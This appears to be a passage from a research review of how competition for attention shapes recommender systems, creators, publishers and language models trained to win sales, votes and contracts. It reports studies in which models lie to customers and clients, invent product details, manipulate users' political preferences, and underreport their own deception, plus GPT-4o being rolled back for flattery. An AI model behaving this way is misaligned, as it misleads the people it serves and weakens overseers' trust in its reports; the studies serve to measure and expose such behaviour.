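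When users' tastes differ, creators may all make the same compromise or they may specialise. For two equally large groups of users, the outcome depends on the angle θ between their tastes and on an exponent β, which measures how steeply costs rise with quality. Creators specialise when β exceeds 2/(1 − cos θ). This threshold is 2 for groups with nothing in common (θ = 90°) and 4 for groups whose tastes overlap more (θ = 60°), regardless of the number of creators. Specialists face less competition and can earn a profit. This might reduce quality, so Jagadeesan and colleagues leave the overall effect on users open.

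Even a perfect ranking can fail users when creators compete for views. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Recommendation Systems with Strategic Content Providers* (Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz, 2018) gives an example with three users and two providers, who could be advertisers in an app. Provider A chooses between two items, and provider B has only one. Each user has a satisfaction score for each item.

| Item | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 |
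|---|---|---|---|
| A's first item | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| A's second item | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| B's item | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The app shows each user the most satisfying item on offer. If A offers the second item, it wins only user 3, and total satisfaction is 2.6. If A offers the first item, it wins users 2 and 3, and the total falls to 2.0. A therefore chooses the first item, which takes a view from B and leaves user 3 with an item worth 0.2 instead of 0.9. A single owner of both companies would get three views either way, so it would have no reason to switch. Competition causes this harm even though there is no bait and the app measures satisfaction perfectly.

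Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz then look for a better rule. They require the app to treat equally satisfying items equally, favour the most satisfying item, never show a user an item that gives them nothing, and decide for each user separately. They prove that no rule meeting these conditions can both always show something and guarantee that providers can settle on fixed items.

Under their alternative rule, the app draws a random number between 0 and 1 and picks at random among the items whose satisfaction is at least that number. If no item qualifies, it shows nothing. In the example, this makes A prefer the second item and raises total satisfaction from 2.0 to 2.145. In other cases, users under either rule can still lose almost all the satisfaction they could have had. When ads merely interrupt, so that users are happiest with none, total satisfaction under the alternative is at least a quarter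 of the maximum. The ordinary rule offers no such guarantee.

*Lower Bias, Higher Welfare* (2025) models creators who compete to match the platform's noisy estimate of each user's taste, while users benefit only if an item fits their real taste. If the platform overestimates everyone's interest in sport, every creator has a reason to make more sports content, even without clickbait. *Optimal Contest Beyond Convexity* (2026) examines how a platform should divide exposure between higher-ranked and lower-ranked items. It uses engagement as a proxy for users' welfare, so it cannot show what happens when engagement and welfare diverge.

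### Recommenders that change their users

In the models so far, users' tastes are fixed. But a recommender can also raise its score by changing those tastes so that users are easier to predict or please, even without a competitor.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, study systems that change the data they will later receive. A news recommender that predicts clicks could become more accurate by learning about its readers, but also by narrowing their interests or driving away those who are hard to predict. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "hidden" if a system behaves as though it weren't there. For example, a system that optimizes only for the next click has no direct incentive to change what readers will want next month.

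They tested whether changes in training could reveal such an incentive. In one test, an agent played a game against its own past self. Cooperating lowered its score by half a point in the current round but raised it by a whole point in the next. The researchers trained the agent to maximize only its score in the current round, so it should never have cooperated, and with ordinary training it almost never did. They then trained many agents at once and regularly replaced the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. In large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate.

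The same method had a similar effect in a simulated news service. In the simulation, showing readers an article increased their interest in its topic, and readers who disliked the top article came back less often. Copying the most accurate recommenders improved accuracy faster but also changed readers' interests and the mix of readers more. Moving systems between environments, so that they could not benefit from their own earlier influence, largely solved the problem in the simple tests but not in the news service.

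This is selection pressure inside a single company. A/B testing could have a similar effect if a team kept the versions that people used most over several weeks. Even if the ranking software optimized only for the next click, the team would be selecting for longer-term influence over users. The experiment shows that this can happen but doesn't measure how often it does on real platforms.

Other recommenders are designed to plan ahead. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) simulated users who behaved more predictably when they had certain tastes. A recommender that maximised long-term engagement moved users towards one of those tastes and scored 7.49, compared with 5.71 for a recommender that considered only the next choice. But when judged by the tastes users had started with, its recommendations scored −0.08, compared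 with 1.99.

Adding a penalty for changing users' tastes solved much of the problem, but reduced the long-term recommender's engagement score by about 30%, to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight. A monopolist might accept it, but a company with a strong rival might not. Competition could therefore make the harm harder to correct, even though it did not cause it. The size of the loss is weak evidence about real services, because the researchers designed the simulation so that manipulation would increase engagement.

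Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, define a recommender as exploiting tampering if it learned to make different recommendations than it would have learned to make if its choices didn't affect users' preferences. They simulated a service that made 30 political recommendations to each user from left-wing, centrist and right-wing sources. In the simulation, seeing articles from the opposing side made partisan users more loyal to their own.

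The recommender learned a three-stage strategy. It first identified which side a user was on, then showed mostly articles from the other side, which the user rarely clicked, and finally switched to the user's own side, where clicks had become more likely. It did not do this to centrists, whom it could not polarise. A simple alternative that tried sources at random and then kept to the most successful one earned about as many clicks. The recommender repeatedly learned to manipulate users even though this gained few extra clicks, so a company might be able to prevent the manipulation without losing many.

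### Whether rival platforms help

*Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson, 2006) shows why competition may not expose and punish companies that take advantage of their customers. For example, a printer might cost $100 to make and use ink with a hidden $40 overcharge. Half the buyers overlook the overcharge, and the other half avoid it by putting $10 worth of effort into finding cheaper ink. The overcharge brings in an average of $20 per buyer, so competition pushes the price of the printer down to $80.

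An honest rival with fair ink prices would have to charge $100 for its printer. It could warn people about the expensive ink, but the warning would help its competitor, because informed buyers would save money by buying the $80 printer and spending $10 to avoid the overcharge. In this example, the hidden charge survives as long as more than 25% of buyers overlook it. Competing companies return the money from the overcharge to buyers through cheaper printers, but careless buyers still pay $120 in total, while careful ones pay $90.

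When sellers compete for advertising space, the platform can end up with the money they make from hidden charges. Each dollar of hidden charges that a seller collects from a sale lets it bid another dollar for the ad. If two sellers' ads are equally likely to lead to a sale, an honest seller loses the auction to one that hides charges.

In *Phishing for Phools* (2015), George Akerlof and Robert Shiller make the broader claim that sellers will eventually exploit any human weakness they can profit from, just as shoppers soon join a short supermarket queue. Their book relies on case studies, however. Their reasoning also predicts that companies will compete to sell solutions to people who know they have a problem and will pay to solve it. The argument for exploitation is therefore strongest where people don't notice the harm.

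In *Breaking Away* (2022), Maurice Stucke calls competition toxic when companies compete to exploit people. He argues that more rivals will not restore privacy as long as behavioural advertising rewards surveillance. Breaking up a platform would then create several companies with the same incentive.

Adding competitors can also make a service worse even when no one is exploited. *Competing AI* (Ginart, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) simulated a fixed number of users choosing among prediction services, each of which learned only from the users who chose it. Users tended to choose whichever service predicted correctly for them, so the services specialised. Users had little choice when there were few services, but when there were many, each had too little data to learn well. In one experiment on recognising hand postures, users got the most accurate predictions with 16 services. The best number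 depended partly on how well users could tell which service suited them.

The ability to judge quality is also central to *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation* (2026), which considers users who can draw on several platforms. It divides the effect of competition into the gain from wider choice and the distortion from platforms' strategic reports about what they offer. For example, if the value of each platform's best item is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, a user with one platform gets 0.5 on average, and one who can find the best of four gets 0.8. But if all four platforms claim a perfect score, the user can only choose at random and gets 0.5 again, so the distortion cancels the whole gain.

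The two creators from the start of the section illustrate how much informed users matter. If users leave when value falls below zero, a platform that ranks by engagement gets videos with an engagement of 15 and a value of 0, while one that ranks by quality gets videos with an engagement of 10 and a value of 10. If platforms earn money in proportion to engagement, a monopolist earns 15 per user by ranking on engagement and 10 by ranking on quality.

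Now suppose there are two platforms. Some users notice which one offers more value and choose it, while the rest split evenly between the two.

| Share of users who notice | What the platforms do |
|---|---|
| Less than a third | Both rank by engagement |
| Between a third and a half | Both rank by engagement or both rank by quality, depending on where they start |
| More than half | Both rank by quality |

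In the middle range, a platform would lose money by being the first to change. If 40% of users notice, two platforms that rank by quality will keep doing so, but two that already rank by engagement will not switch back. A public campaign that raised the share of users who notice from 30% to 40% could therefore prevent a decline but not reverse one.

In this version, competition never leaves users worse off than a profit-maximising monopolist would, but it can if platforms win users in some other way. Suppose phone makers sell the default app slot to the highest bidder. A platform that ranks by engagement can pay up to 15 per user, while one that ranks by quality can pay at most 10, so the engagement platform wins. Owners who cared about quality could accept the lower profit if they had a monopoly, but in this auction they would lose their users.

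People who notice the difference between platforms may still not switch, because they also want to be where their friends are. *Platform Competition with User-Generated Content* (2025) models a user's benefit from a platform as a combination of its content quality, the amount of advertising and the number of other users. If someone values having everyone on the platform as much as one unit of quality, they will stay on a platform with 80% of users until it is more than 0.6 units worse than a rival with the other 20%. Rules that let people message friends on other platforms would reduce the larger platform's advantage and make competition more likely to help users.

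Users who are well informed and can easily switch platforms still protect only themselves. If they enjoy videos that insult or endanger other people, a platform that removes those videos will lose users to one that doesn't, and it will lose more of them when switching is easier.

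## Experiments that train language models to win customers, votes and contracts

The economic models of competing creators assume that misleading people raises a creator's score. Several research groups have tested this assumption on language models. They reward a model for winning customers, votes or contracts, and measure its honesty separately. The results can show whether a model becomes less honest as it gets better at winning, but it is harder to tell whether competition is the cause.

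### Training on an audience's choices

In *Moloch's Bargain*, Batu El and James Zou of Stanford trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from congressional candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. Each of the three tasks had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing. El and Zou instructed the models to write persuasive messages that stayed true to the source.

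The audience consisted of 20 characters, all played by GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. The two characters that the paper prints are Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and an embittered actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*. Training had four steps:

1. The model writes two drafts about the same item.
2. Each character reads both drafts, comments on them and picks one.
3. The researchers keep the draft that most characters preferred and discard the other.
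4. They fine-tune the model on the winning drafts.

This method is called rejection fine-tuning. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learns to predict the characters' comments, and this may teach it which parts of a pitch worked. Each model went through the training items once.

GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, then checked every test message against its source for five kinds of harm:

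- **Misrepresentation in sales:** conduct that consumer law would probably treat as unfair or deceptive.
- **Disinformation in elections:** numbers or statistics that do not appear in the biography.
- **Populism in elections:** charged phrases such as "take back" or "the system is broken".
- **Disinformation on social media:** numbers or statistics that do not appear in the article.
- **Unsafe encouragement on social media:** praise or encouragement for dangerous, harmful or illegal acts.

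In one example, the untrained model wrote a pitch for a watch case that didn't mention its material. After rejection fine-tuning, the pitch included the phrase "high-quality materials". After training with text feedback, it described the case as silicone, which was not in the product description.

### What the headline percentages measure

*Moloch's Bargain* appeared in 2026 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. Its abstract reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. For elections, it reports a 4.9% gain in votes alongside 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populism. For social media, it reports a 7.5% gain in engagement alongside 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour.

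The gains and the harms are in different units. A gain is how many percentage points above 50% the trained model's win rate was against its untrained version, so "6.3%" means it won 56.3% of the choices. A harm is a relative change in the share of messages that GPT-4o flagged. The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing is from 2.28% to 2.60% of pitches, or about three more in 1,024.

Some of the pairs also combine different models or training methods, as the full results show.

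| | Qwen, untrained | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | Qwen, text feedback | Llama, untrained | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | Llama, text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: choices won | 50% | 50.1% | 50.5% | 50% | 56.3% | 55.9% |
| Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Elections: choices won | 50% | 52.4% | 53.0% | 50% | 54.2% | 54.9% |
| Disinformation | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
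| Populism | 26.69% | 30.01% | 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.45% | 24.97% |
| Social media: choices won | 50% | 55.4% | 57.5% | 50% | 52.8% | 52.4% |
| Disinformation | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |
| Unsafe encouragement | 1.60% | 1.69% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.24% | 1.37% |

The sales and election figures combine results from different model versions. In sales, the 6.3-point gain comes from Llama after rejection fine-tuning, but the 14.0% rise in misrepresentation comes from Llama after text feedback. Misrepresentation rose only 5.7% in the rejection fine-tuned version. In elections, the 4.9-point gain comes from Llama, while the figures for disinformation and populism come from Qwen. The Llama version with that gain produced 26.2% more disinformation and 8.5% more populism, so combining versions did not always make the harm look worse. All three social media figures come from the same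 version of Qwen.

Two results do not fit the idea that a model succeeds by becoming less honest. Qwen's misrepresentation rose by 57% after rejection fine-tuning, but its sales barely rose. Llama won more likes on social media after text feedback, while its disinformation fell by 29%. Qwen's disinformation nearly tripled, but it still invented numbers less often than Llama did.

### How firm the harms are

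Many of the changes are small in absolute terms. Qwen's 57% rise in misrepresentation is from about 9 pitches in 1,024 to about 15. If the two sets of pitches were independent samples, chance would produce a gap that large about a quarter of the time. Chance is a much less plausible explanation for the rise in Qwen's social media disinformation, from about 17 posts to about 49. El and Zou ran each check three times, which shows how consistently GPT-4o judges the same messages but not how much the results would vary if they trained the models again.

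The share of flagged messages rose in 18 of 20 comparisons, which covered two models, two training methods and five kinds of harm. The consistent direction of the changes is more impressive than their size. Both exceptions were for social media disinformation by Llama.

El and Zou then repeated the experiment with a different audience, which they described by age, sex, education, income and whether the person lived in a city. On average, the trained models gained more sales and votes with this audience than with the first, but the harms were weaker, which suggests that the gains did not depend on dishonesty. The share of flagged messages rose in only 13 of 20 comparisons. Election disinformation did not change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell by about 6%.

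Populism is the most consistent result, rising by 6% to 25% in all eight comparisons across the two audiences. It is also the least clearly harmful, since a candidate can honestly promise to fight for the people.

The disinformation checks count any number missing from the source, even a true one the model remembered, but they miss invented quotations that contain no number. In the paper's example, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing and the trained model wrote 80. When people reviewed 20 messages for each kind of harm, they agreed with 18 of GPT-4o's labels for four kinds and 16 for unsafe encouragement. Samples of 20 are too small to detect a false-alarm rate of 1%, which would be enough to account for all of the untrained Qwen's misrepresentation. But a constant rate of false alarms could not explain an increase.

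### The missing comparison

During training, the audience compared two drafts from the same model. A monopolist would follow the same procedure if it tested two versions of its own advertisement and kept the more popular one. *Moloch's Bargain* therefore shows what can happen when people select messages by an audience's approval. It cannot show whether a rival makes things worse, because El and Zou did not train a comparison model without a contest.

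Two comparison models would have helped. One would learn from randomly chosen drafts, which would show how much fine-tuning alone changes a model's honesty, regardless of audience preferences. The other would learn from ratings of single drafts, which would keep the reward for pleasing an audience but remove the contest.

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) introduces KnownLieBench, a test in which a model acts as a customer-service agent for a company that wants to avoid paying what it owes. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3.1-8B on dialogues in which it had lied and another on dialogues in which it had not. They then measured how often the models' lies succeeded in conversations that gave them no reason to lie. The success rate rose from 41% to 77% in the copy trained towards lying, and to 76% in the copy trained towards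 honesty. The researchers therefore attribute the increase to fine-tuning on this kind of dialogue, whichever behaviour it rewarded, although without the second copy they could easily have attributed it to the reward for lying.

*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) comes closer to testing the pursuit of profit without a rival. Two models bargain over a cheap item such as a bag of rice. If, for example, the seller could get $1 for it on the open market and the buyer would have to pay $2 there, both gain from any price in between. In each round, they send each other a message and name a price. If the buyer offers at least what the seller asks, they trade at the midpoint of the two prices. If they never agree, neither gains anything.

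The researchers trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, here its share of the dollar at stake. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rated Qwen3-8B's honesty on a scale where 0 means outright lies, 2 means withholding information without lying, and 4 means being fully helpful even at its own expense.

In the main tests, the trained model knew the other side's limit, while the untrained opponent knew only a range. In the rice example, a trained buyer lowered the average price by about 45 cents, and its honesty rating fell by about 0.35. A trained seller raised the price by 35 or 47 cents, and its honesty rating fell by 0.44 or 0.72, depending on the training algorithm. The more aggressive seller charged slightly more than $2 on average, so buyers would have done better on the open market. Its deal rate was also 28 percentage points lower than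 the untrained seller's.

The reward included no term for deception, and there was only one seller. A reward for profit can therefore make a model less honest even without competition between sellers. The experiment did not test whether a second seller would have made the first more honest, by giving buyers a better offer, or less honest, by threatening its sales.

Earlier studies had found similar effects. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives*, by Miceli-Barone and colleagues, cites work by Williams and colleagues showing that optimising a model for human feedback can teach it to manipulate vulnerable users. It also cites the 2023 Machiavelli benchmark, in which Pan and colleagues found a trade-off between earning rewards and behaving ethically.

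### Models that already deceived

A model that begins by telling the truth has a long way to drift. In some of these experiments, the models began by deceiving.

In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) built 50 scenarios in which two models bid for a client's contract. Each bidder had a private profile listing its real abilities, costs and deadlines. GPT-4o played both the client, who saw only what the bidders said, and an auditor, who could compare their statements with the profiles.

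The "evolution" changed a model's instructions and left the model itself alone. After a bidding session, the model read the transcript, drew a lesson from it and rewrote its own instructions. The researchers allowed only one such round, to isolate its immediate effect. These are the results when the instructions neither allowed nor forbade deception:

| Model | Bids won: before → after | Sessions with any deception: before → after | Turns with deception: before → after |
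|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 8% → 44% | 88% → 94% | 52% → 68% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4% → 20% | 84% → 92% | 40% → 60% |
| Kimi K2 | 2% → 32% | 88% → 92% | 44% → 56% |
| GPT-5 | 6% → 48% | 94% → 98% | 64% → 78% |
| Grok 4 | 10% → 40% | 86% → 90% | 36% → 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% → 36% | 90% → 96% | 54% → 70% |

Every model deceived the client in more than 80% of sessions before any reflection, so reflection strengthened an existing habit. The tested model also won just 2% to 10% of bids against a single rival, which suggests that it usually had the weaker offer. If so, an informed client would have given many of the contracts it later won to the other bidder.

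More frequent lying probably does not explain why the models won more often after reflection. On average, deception rose from 48% to 63% of turns after reflection, and the win rate rose from 6% to 37%. In a separate condition, the researchers told the models that they could deceive, and deception rose to 67% of turns, but the win rate reached only 7%. The models that reflected may have learned to lie more convincingly, or to address the client's needs better in ways unrelated to lying.

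Ying and colleagues call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning that once it is common, no rare alternative can displace it. A single round of reflection cannot establish this. Testing it would require adding some honest agents to a population of deceivers and running enough rounds to see whether honesty spreads.

The researchers also told some models to favour honest strategies when they reflected. Gemini then won every bid, so the instruction did not put it at a disadvantage. But Gemini and Kimi made more than five deceptive claims per session after this guided reflection, compared with fewer than four after unguided reflection, although they made them in fewer turns.

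Deceptive strategies also carried over better to new contracts. In nine unfamiliar scenarios, versions of Gemini and Qwen that had reflected on how to deceive won every bid. Qwen won 67% of bids after honesty-guided reflection, and models that had not reflected won between 11% and 22%.

Learning to deceive also made some models worse at recognising their own deception. After unguided reflection, the models acknowledged every deception the auditor found. After reflecting on how to deceive, Gemini and Qwen missed about 30%, often because they described a false claim as a legitimate tactic. A company that relied on a model's own reports would therefore get less warning as the model became more deceptive.

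KnownLieBench shows more variation in how models behave before such training. It first checks that a model knows what the customer is entitled to, such as a refund to their bank card, then adds a private note saying that the company wants to avoid such refunds. The note doesn't mention lying. Across 18 models, the note led to lies in about a quarter of cases. Without it, none of the models with published figures lied in more than about 2% of cases. With the note, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 never lied, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied more than half the time. Choosing a different model or editing a note could change how often a company's customers are lied to far more than any of the training in this study.

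Rewarding Llama-3.1-8B for reaching the outcome that the company preferred barely changed how often it lied. Before training, it lied in 51% of the cases in which the customer had a valid claim. After 50 steps of online training, in which a model learns from new conversations as it goes, it lied in 53%. The margin of error for that change ran from a fall of 6 points to a rise of 10. Fine-tuning the model instead on past dialogues that had ended in the company's favour resulted in a rate of 52%. Only fine-tuning on dialogues that had ended in the customer's favour clearly changed the rate, reducing it to 40%.

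This null result is weaker evidence than it looks. Only 10% of the model's original dialogues ended as the company wanted, compared with 49% that ended as the customer wanted, so the model had far fewer examples of the company's success to learn from. The online training was also brief and used a batch size of four, whereas each training step in *Used Car Salesbots?* drew on 1,024 simulated negotiations. These limitations may explain why a reward for profit clearly reduced honesty in *Used Car Salesbots?* but had no clear effect in this study, though the tasks also differ.

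### When dishonesty pays

Selection favours dishonest models only if dishonesty helps them win. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) examined this with 13 models that negotiated with one another over job offers, price quotes and licences, in scenarios adapted from business school courses. It measured how the two sides divided the "pie", the total they gained by making a deal instead of walking away. Other models judged from the transcripts how often each negotiator lied and what reputation it deserved.

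Negotiators who lied more than their opponents tended to get a larger share, by about 1.9 percentage points for a typical difference in lying. Those with better reputations tended to get a smaller share, by about 1.8 points for a typical difference in reputation. The negotiations were separate, so nobody could refuse to deal with a known liar the next time, which is how reputation usually protects honest businesses. These results are also only correlations, and someone who bargains hard may get more and seem less pleasant without lying.

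Comparisons between models suggest the opposite. Grok 4 lied in about 11% of cases and still negotiated competitively, while Gemini 3 Pro lied in about 40%. GPT-5 did best in single-issue price bargaining and had one of the two best reputations. A company could therefore choose a negotiating model that was skilled and fairly honest, even if an occasional lie would have earned slightly more.

Models lied more when the other side could not check what they said. The lie rate of OpenAI's o4-mini-high was 6% in negotiations over several terms and 47% in negotiations over price alone. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people who haggle over price rely on hard-to-verify stories about costs, deadlines and rival quotes.

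Miceli-Barone and colleagues also tested five larger or newer models without training them. The side that knew both price limits usually misled the other about its own limit but generally got the worse deal. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 sold to a buyer who did not know the seller's limit, the seller kept only 29% of the gains from the trade. The uninformed buyers opened with bold offers, and the informed sellers conceded.

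Training taught Qwen3-8B buyers to profit from their messages. In one test, trained buyers lowered the price by about 22 cents on the dollar when they could send messages, but by only 1 cent when they could not. Trained sellers relied more on aggressive prices. They still got higher prices without messages, but closed hardly any deals.

The audience in *Moloch's Bargain* saw only the two messages, not the product description or news article behind them, so it had no way to catch a lie. El and Zou acknowledge that real users could draw on other knowledge and punish fabrications. Suppose an invented detail raises a pitch's chance of winning from 50% to 56% among customers who don't spot it, but everyone who spots it chooses the rival. The detail then helps the pitch only if fewer than about 11% of customers spot it.

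In KnownLieBench, the simulated customers could look up the company's policy. Among the 11 models that lied most, distrustful customers caught 72% of lies, and even trusting ones caught 32%. Training on the choices of customers like these could make a model more honest. But customers discover many lies only after they buy, such as when a case sold as silicone turns out to be plastic. A seller that trained its model on sales would still reward that lie, but might not if it subtracted returns.

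### From simulated audiences to deployed systems

GPT-4o mini simulated all 20 characters in *Moloch's Bargain*, so they are less varied than 20 people and may share its biases. A model trained to win their approval could learn what works on GPT-4o mini, which may differ from what works on shoppers or voters. The results changed considerably when the researchers changed only the characters' descriptions, so replacing the characters with real people could change the results even more.

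*PieArena* had GPT-5 negotiate with business students who had just finished a negotiation course. GPT-5 took 60% of the gains when they haggled over a property. In a job negotiation, the students got 54%, a lead small enough to be due to chance. Models can therefore negotiate about as well as trained people. But *PieArena* did not train GPT-5 on the students' responses, so it cannot show whether learning from human customers would make a model more deceptive.

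Results from small models may not carry over to the large ones that companies deploy. GPT-5.5 never lied about refunds in KnownLieBench, but its honesty rating in *Used Car Salesbots?* was only about 1.2 out of 4 when it bargained with access to the other side's limit. It may treat bluffing over a price as acceptable and denying someone a refund as wrong. The studies also measure honesty differently, since a misleading but technically true statement lowers the bargaining score but doesn't count as a lie about a refund. A company that tested a model in one of these settings would learn little about its behavior in the other.

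Miceli-Barone and colleagues also switched off Qwen's reasoning to save money, so it answered without first working through the problem in writing. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) found that several families of models chose the honest option in moral dilemmas more often when they reasoned first, and that longer reasoning generally helped. But those models earned no reward for choosing the dishonest option. In the bidding experiment, GPT-5 reasoned before it answered and still deceived the client in 94% of sessions before reflection.

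The training was also short, lasting one pass through the data, 50 online steps or a single round of reflection. None of these experiments followed a model through several rounds of release, feedback and retraining. Commercial chatbots go through such rounds, including GPT-4o, which OpenAI once had to roll back because it flattered users. Later rounds could increase the harm, or remove it if customers learned to recognise a misleading style.

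Companies can also intervene in ways most of these experiments leave out. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's own service, OpenAI rejected the election task as unsafe. It accepted the sales and social media tasks, where training other models with the same method had increased misrepresentation and made-up numbers.

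## How publishers, creators and other people respond to competition for attention

Most of the training experiments used simulated audiences, but Upworthy, an American news site founded in 2012, tested its headlines on real readers and later let researchers publish the results. Its editors commonly had to draft 25 headlines for a story. They chose the most promising few and compared them in an A/B test.

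Click rates sometimes differed widely between headlines for the same story. In one test of headlines about a girl's reaction to some cartoons, 1.10% of the people who saw a headline ending "But It Still Crushed Me" clicked on it, compared with 0.66% for one about what her answer revealed about the world.

*Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 12,448 of these tests, which compared 53,699 headlines. The average click rate was 1.39%. In a headline of typical length, about 15 words, each negative word such as "wrong" or "awful" raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These changes are relative, so one more negative word would raise the average rate from 1.39% to 1.42%, or about 32 extra clicks per 100,000 times the site showed the headline.

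Robertson and colleagues committed to their predictions before receiving the main data, and two of the predictions failed. Words expressing fear lowered clicks, and words expressing anger made no clear difference. Moral language also lowered clicks. Sharing seems to follow a different pattern. Across 2.7 million Facebook and Twitter posts by news outlets and politicians, *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* found that language about political opponents increased shares almost five times as much as negative language did. Because friends see what people share but not what they click, a publisher seeking shares has more reason to attack someone than one seeking clicks.

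### How a small advantage adds up

An editor running a single test would not notice the 2.3% effect of an extra negative word, because the average headline in the data received about 52 clicks, and chance alone would often move that number by 14% in either direction. With that much noise, a headline with one extra negative word would beat an otherwise equal one about 55% of the time. Over 10,000 such tests, it would win about 930 more than it lost. If editors copied each winner's wording into their next story, negative wording could spread from a tenth of headlines to half in about 24 rounds.

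Positive words remained slightly more common than negative ones in Upworthy's headlines, at 2.83% of all words against 2.62%. The site presented itself as a positive outlet, and its editors may have kept to that aim. They could also gain more clicks by lengthening a headline than by making it more negative. Click rates fell steeply as the site aged, by far more than a few negative words could offset. Robertson and colleagues suggest that readers had grown used to the style.

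One of the founders' early successes was to rename a video called "Zach Wahls Speaks About Family" as "Two Lesbians Had a Baby and This is What They Got", which drew 17 million views. According to *When curiosity gaps backfire*, other publishers widely adopted headlines that withhold the main point, until Facebook began showing fewer of them. The copying is consistent with the selection argument, but Facebook limited these headlines even though they were good at getting clicks.

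The Upworthy archive has one known fault, which Matias, Munger and colleagues (2024) reported in *Author Correction*. Its tests from June 2013 to January 2014, 22% of the total, were probably not random, because a web cache seems to have shown everyone one headline for a while and then switched to the next. Robertson and colleagues repeated their analysis without those tests and got nearly identical results, according to Matias (2024). A more basic limit is that Upworthy recorded clicks but not whether readers were glad they had clicked. A sad headline may also accurately describe a sad story.

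### When the rules change

Headline tests reveal what readers reward. To find out whether publishers respond, researchers look for a date on which the reward changed.

Newspapers publish many articles both in print and online, so the print headline is a rough guide to what editors would write if they didn't have to consider social media feeds. *Platforms as Editors* (Shen, 2025) compared the two versions for eleven large US newspapers. The online headlines were more negative on average and used more of the phrases that distinguish Democrats from Republicans in Congress. On July 19, 2022, Facebook announced that it had changed its feed to show less political content. Before the announcement, the more slanted a print headline was, the more the online version tended to differ from it. In the three weeks afterwards, that relationship weakened by about 43%, while emotional tone did not change.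 Views per post fell by about a quarter but engagement per view held steady, so the newspapers were probably reacting to the algorithm rather than a change in readers' tastes.

In Shen's economic model, Facebook's ranking accounts for about 90% of the extra online slant. The event itself supports a narrower claim, that after the announcement, stories with heavily slanted print headlines got more slanted online headlines, relative to other stories. Editors seem to have rewritten headlines less, which doesn't necessarily make a feed more neutral. The measure of slant is also crude. It rates "Republicans' 4-Step Plan to Repeal the Affordable Care Act" as strongly left-leaning and the print version, which calls the law "the Care Act", as neutral, though few readers would see any political difference between them.

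Publishers differ in how quickly they adapt. Chiou and Tucker (2025), in *Algorithms and Online News*, found that when Facebook demoted engagement bait, newer news sites lost visitors from Facebook relative to Twitter. They also found some evidence that more internet-savvy sites recovered sooner. These sites may have stopped using engagement bait or found a kind that Facebook did not yet recognise, and visitor counts cannot show which.

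Creators adjust to payment rules as well. In November 2015, YouTube launched a tool for placing ad breaks. At the time, videos had to last at least ten minutes to carry several breaks. Kerkhof (2024), in *Advertising and Content Differentiation*, studied more than a million videos by over 15,000 German YouTubers. Those who could add more breaks cut their production of mainstream content by about 20 percentage points and moved towards niche subjects. The likely reason is that viewers dislike ads, so a creator who adds more may lose viewers to someone with a similar video, and a niche has fewer similar videos. In this case, competition gave viewers more variety along with more ads.

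Some creators describe these adjustments openly. An executive at Whistle Sports, a digital video network, told the trade publication Digiday, "We're trying to generate watch time because we know that's favorable to YouTube."

Writers can also keep adapting to a ranking rule that never changes. *CHASE* (2026) simulates this with three language models. One ranks documents, another rewrites them to rank higher, and a third judges their quality. Over 20 rounds, the features the ranker favoured became less closely related to judged quality. The pattern varied widely across the six subject areas, and no human readers took part. The simulation is therefore better evidence that this can happen than of how fast it happens on the web.

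### Learning from likes

Most people who post on social media earn likes and shares instead of money. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021), Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues asked whether this feedback teaches people to express more outrage. They defined outrage as anger, disgust or contempt at a perceived wrong, together with blame or a wish to punish. They trained a classifier on 26,000 labelled tweets and applied it to 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. Half the users had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's nomination to the US Supreme Court, and half about a passenger United Airlines had forcibly removed from an overbooked plane.

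If a user's outraged tweets received twice the usual number of likes and shares, the user expressed 2–3% more outrage the next day. The estimate adjusts for how much the person tweeted, how many followers they had and the response to their other tweets. Brady and colleagues also checked for events that affected everyone on the same day. But a quarrel within one user's circle could still cause both the extra likes one day and the extra outrage the next.

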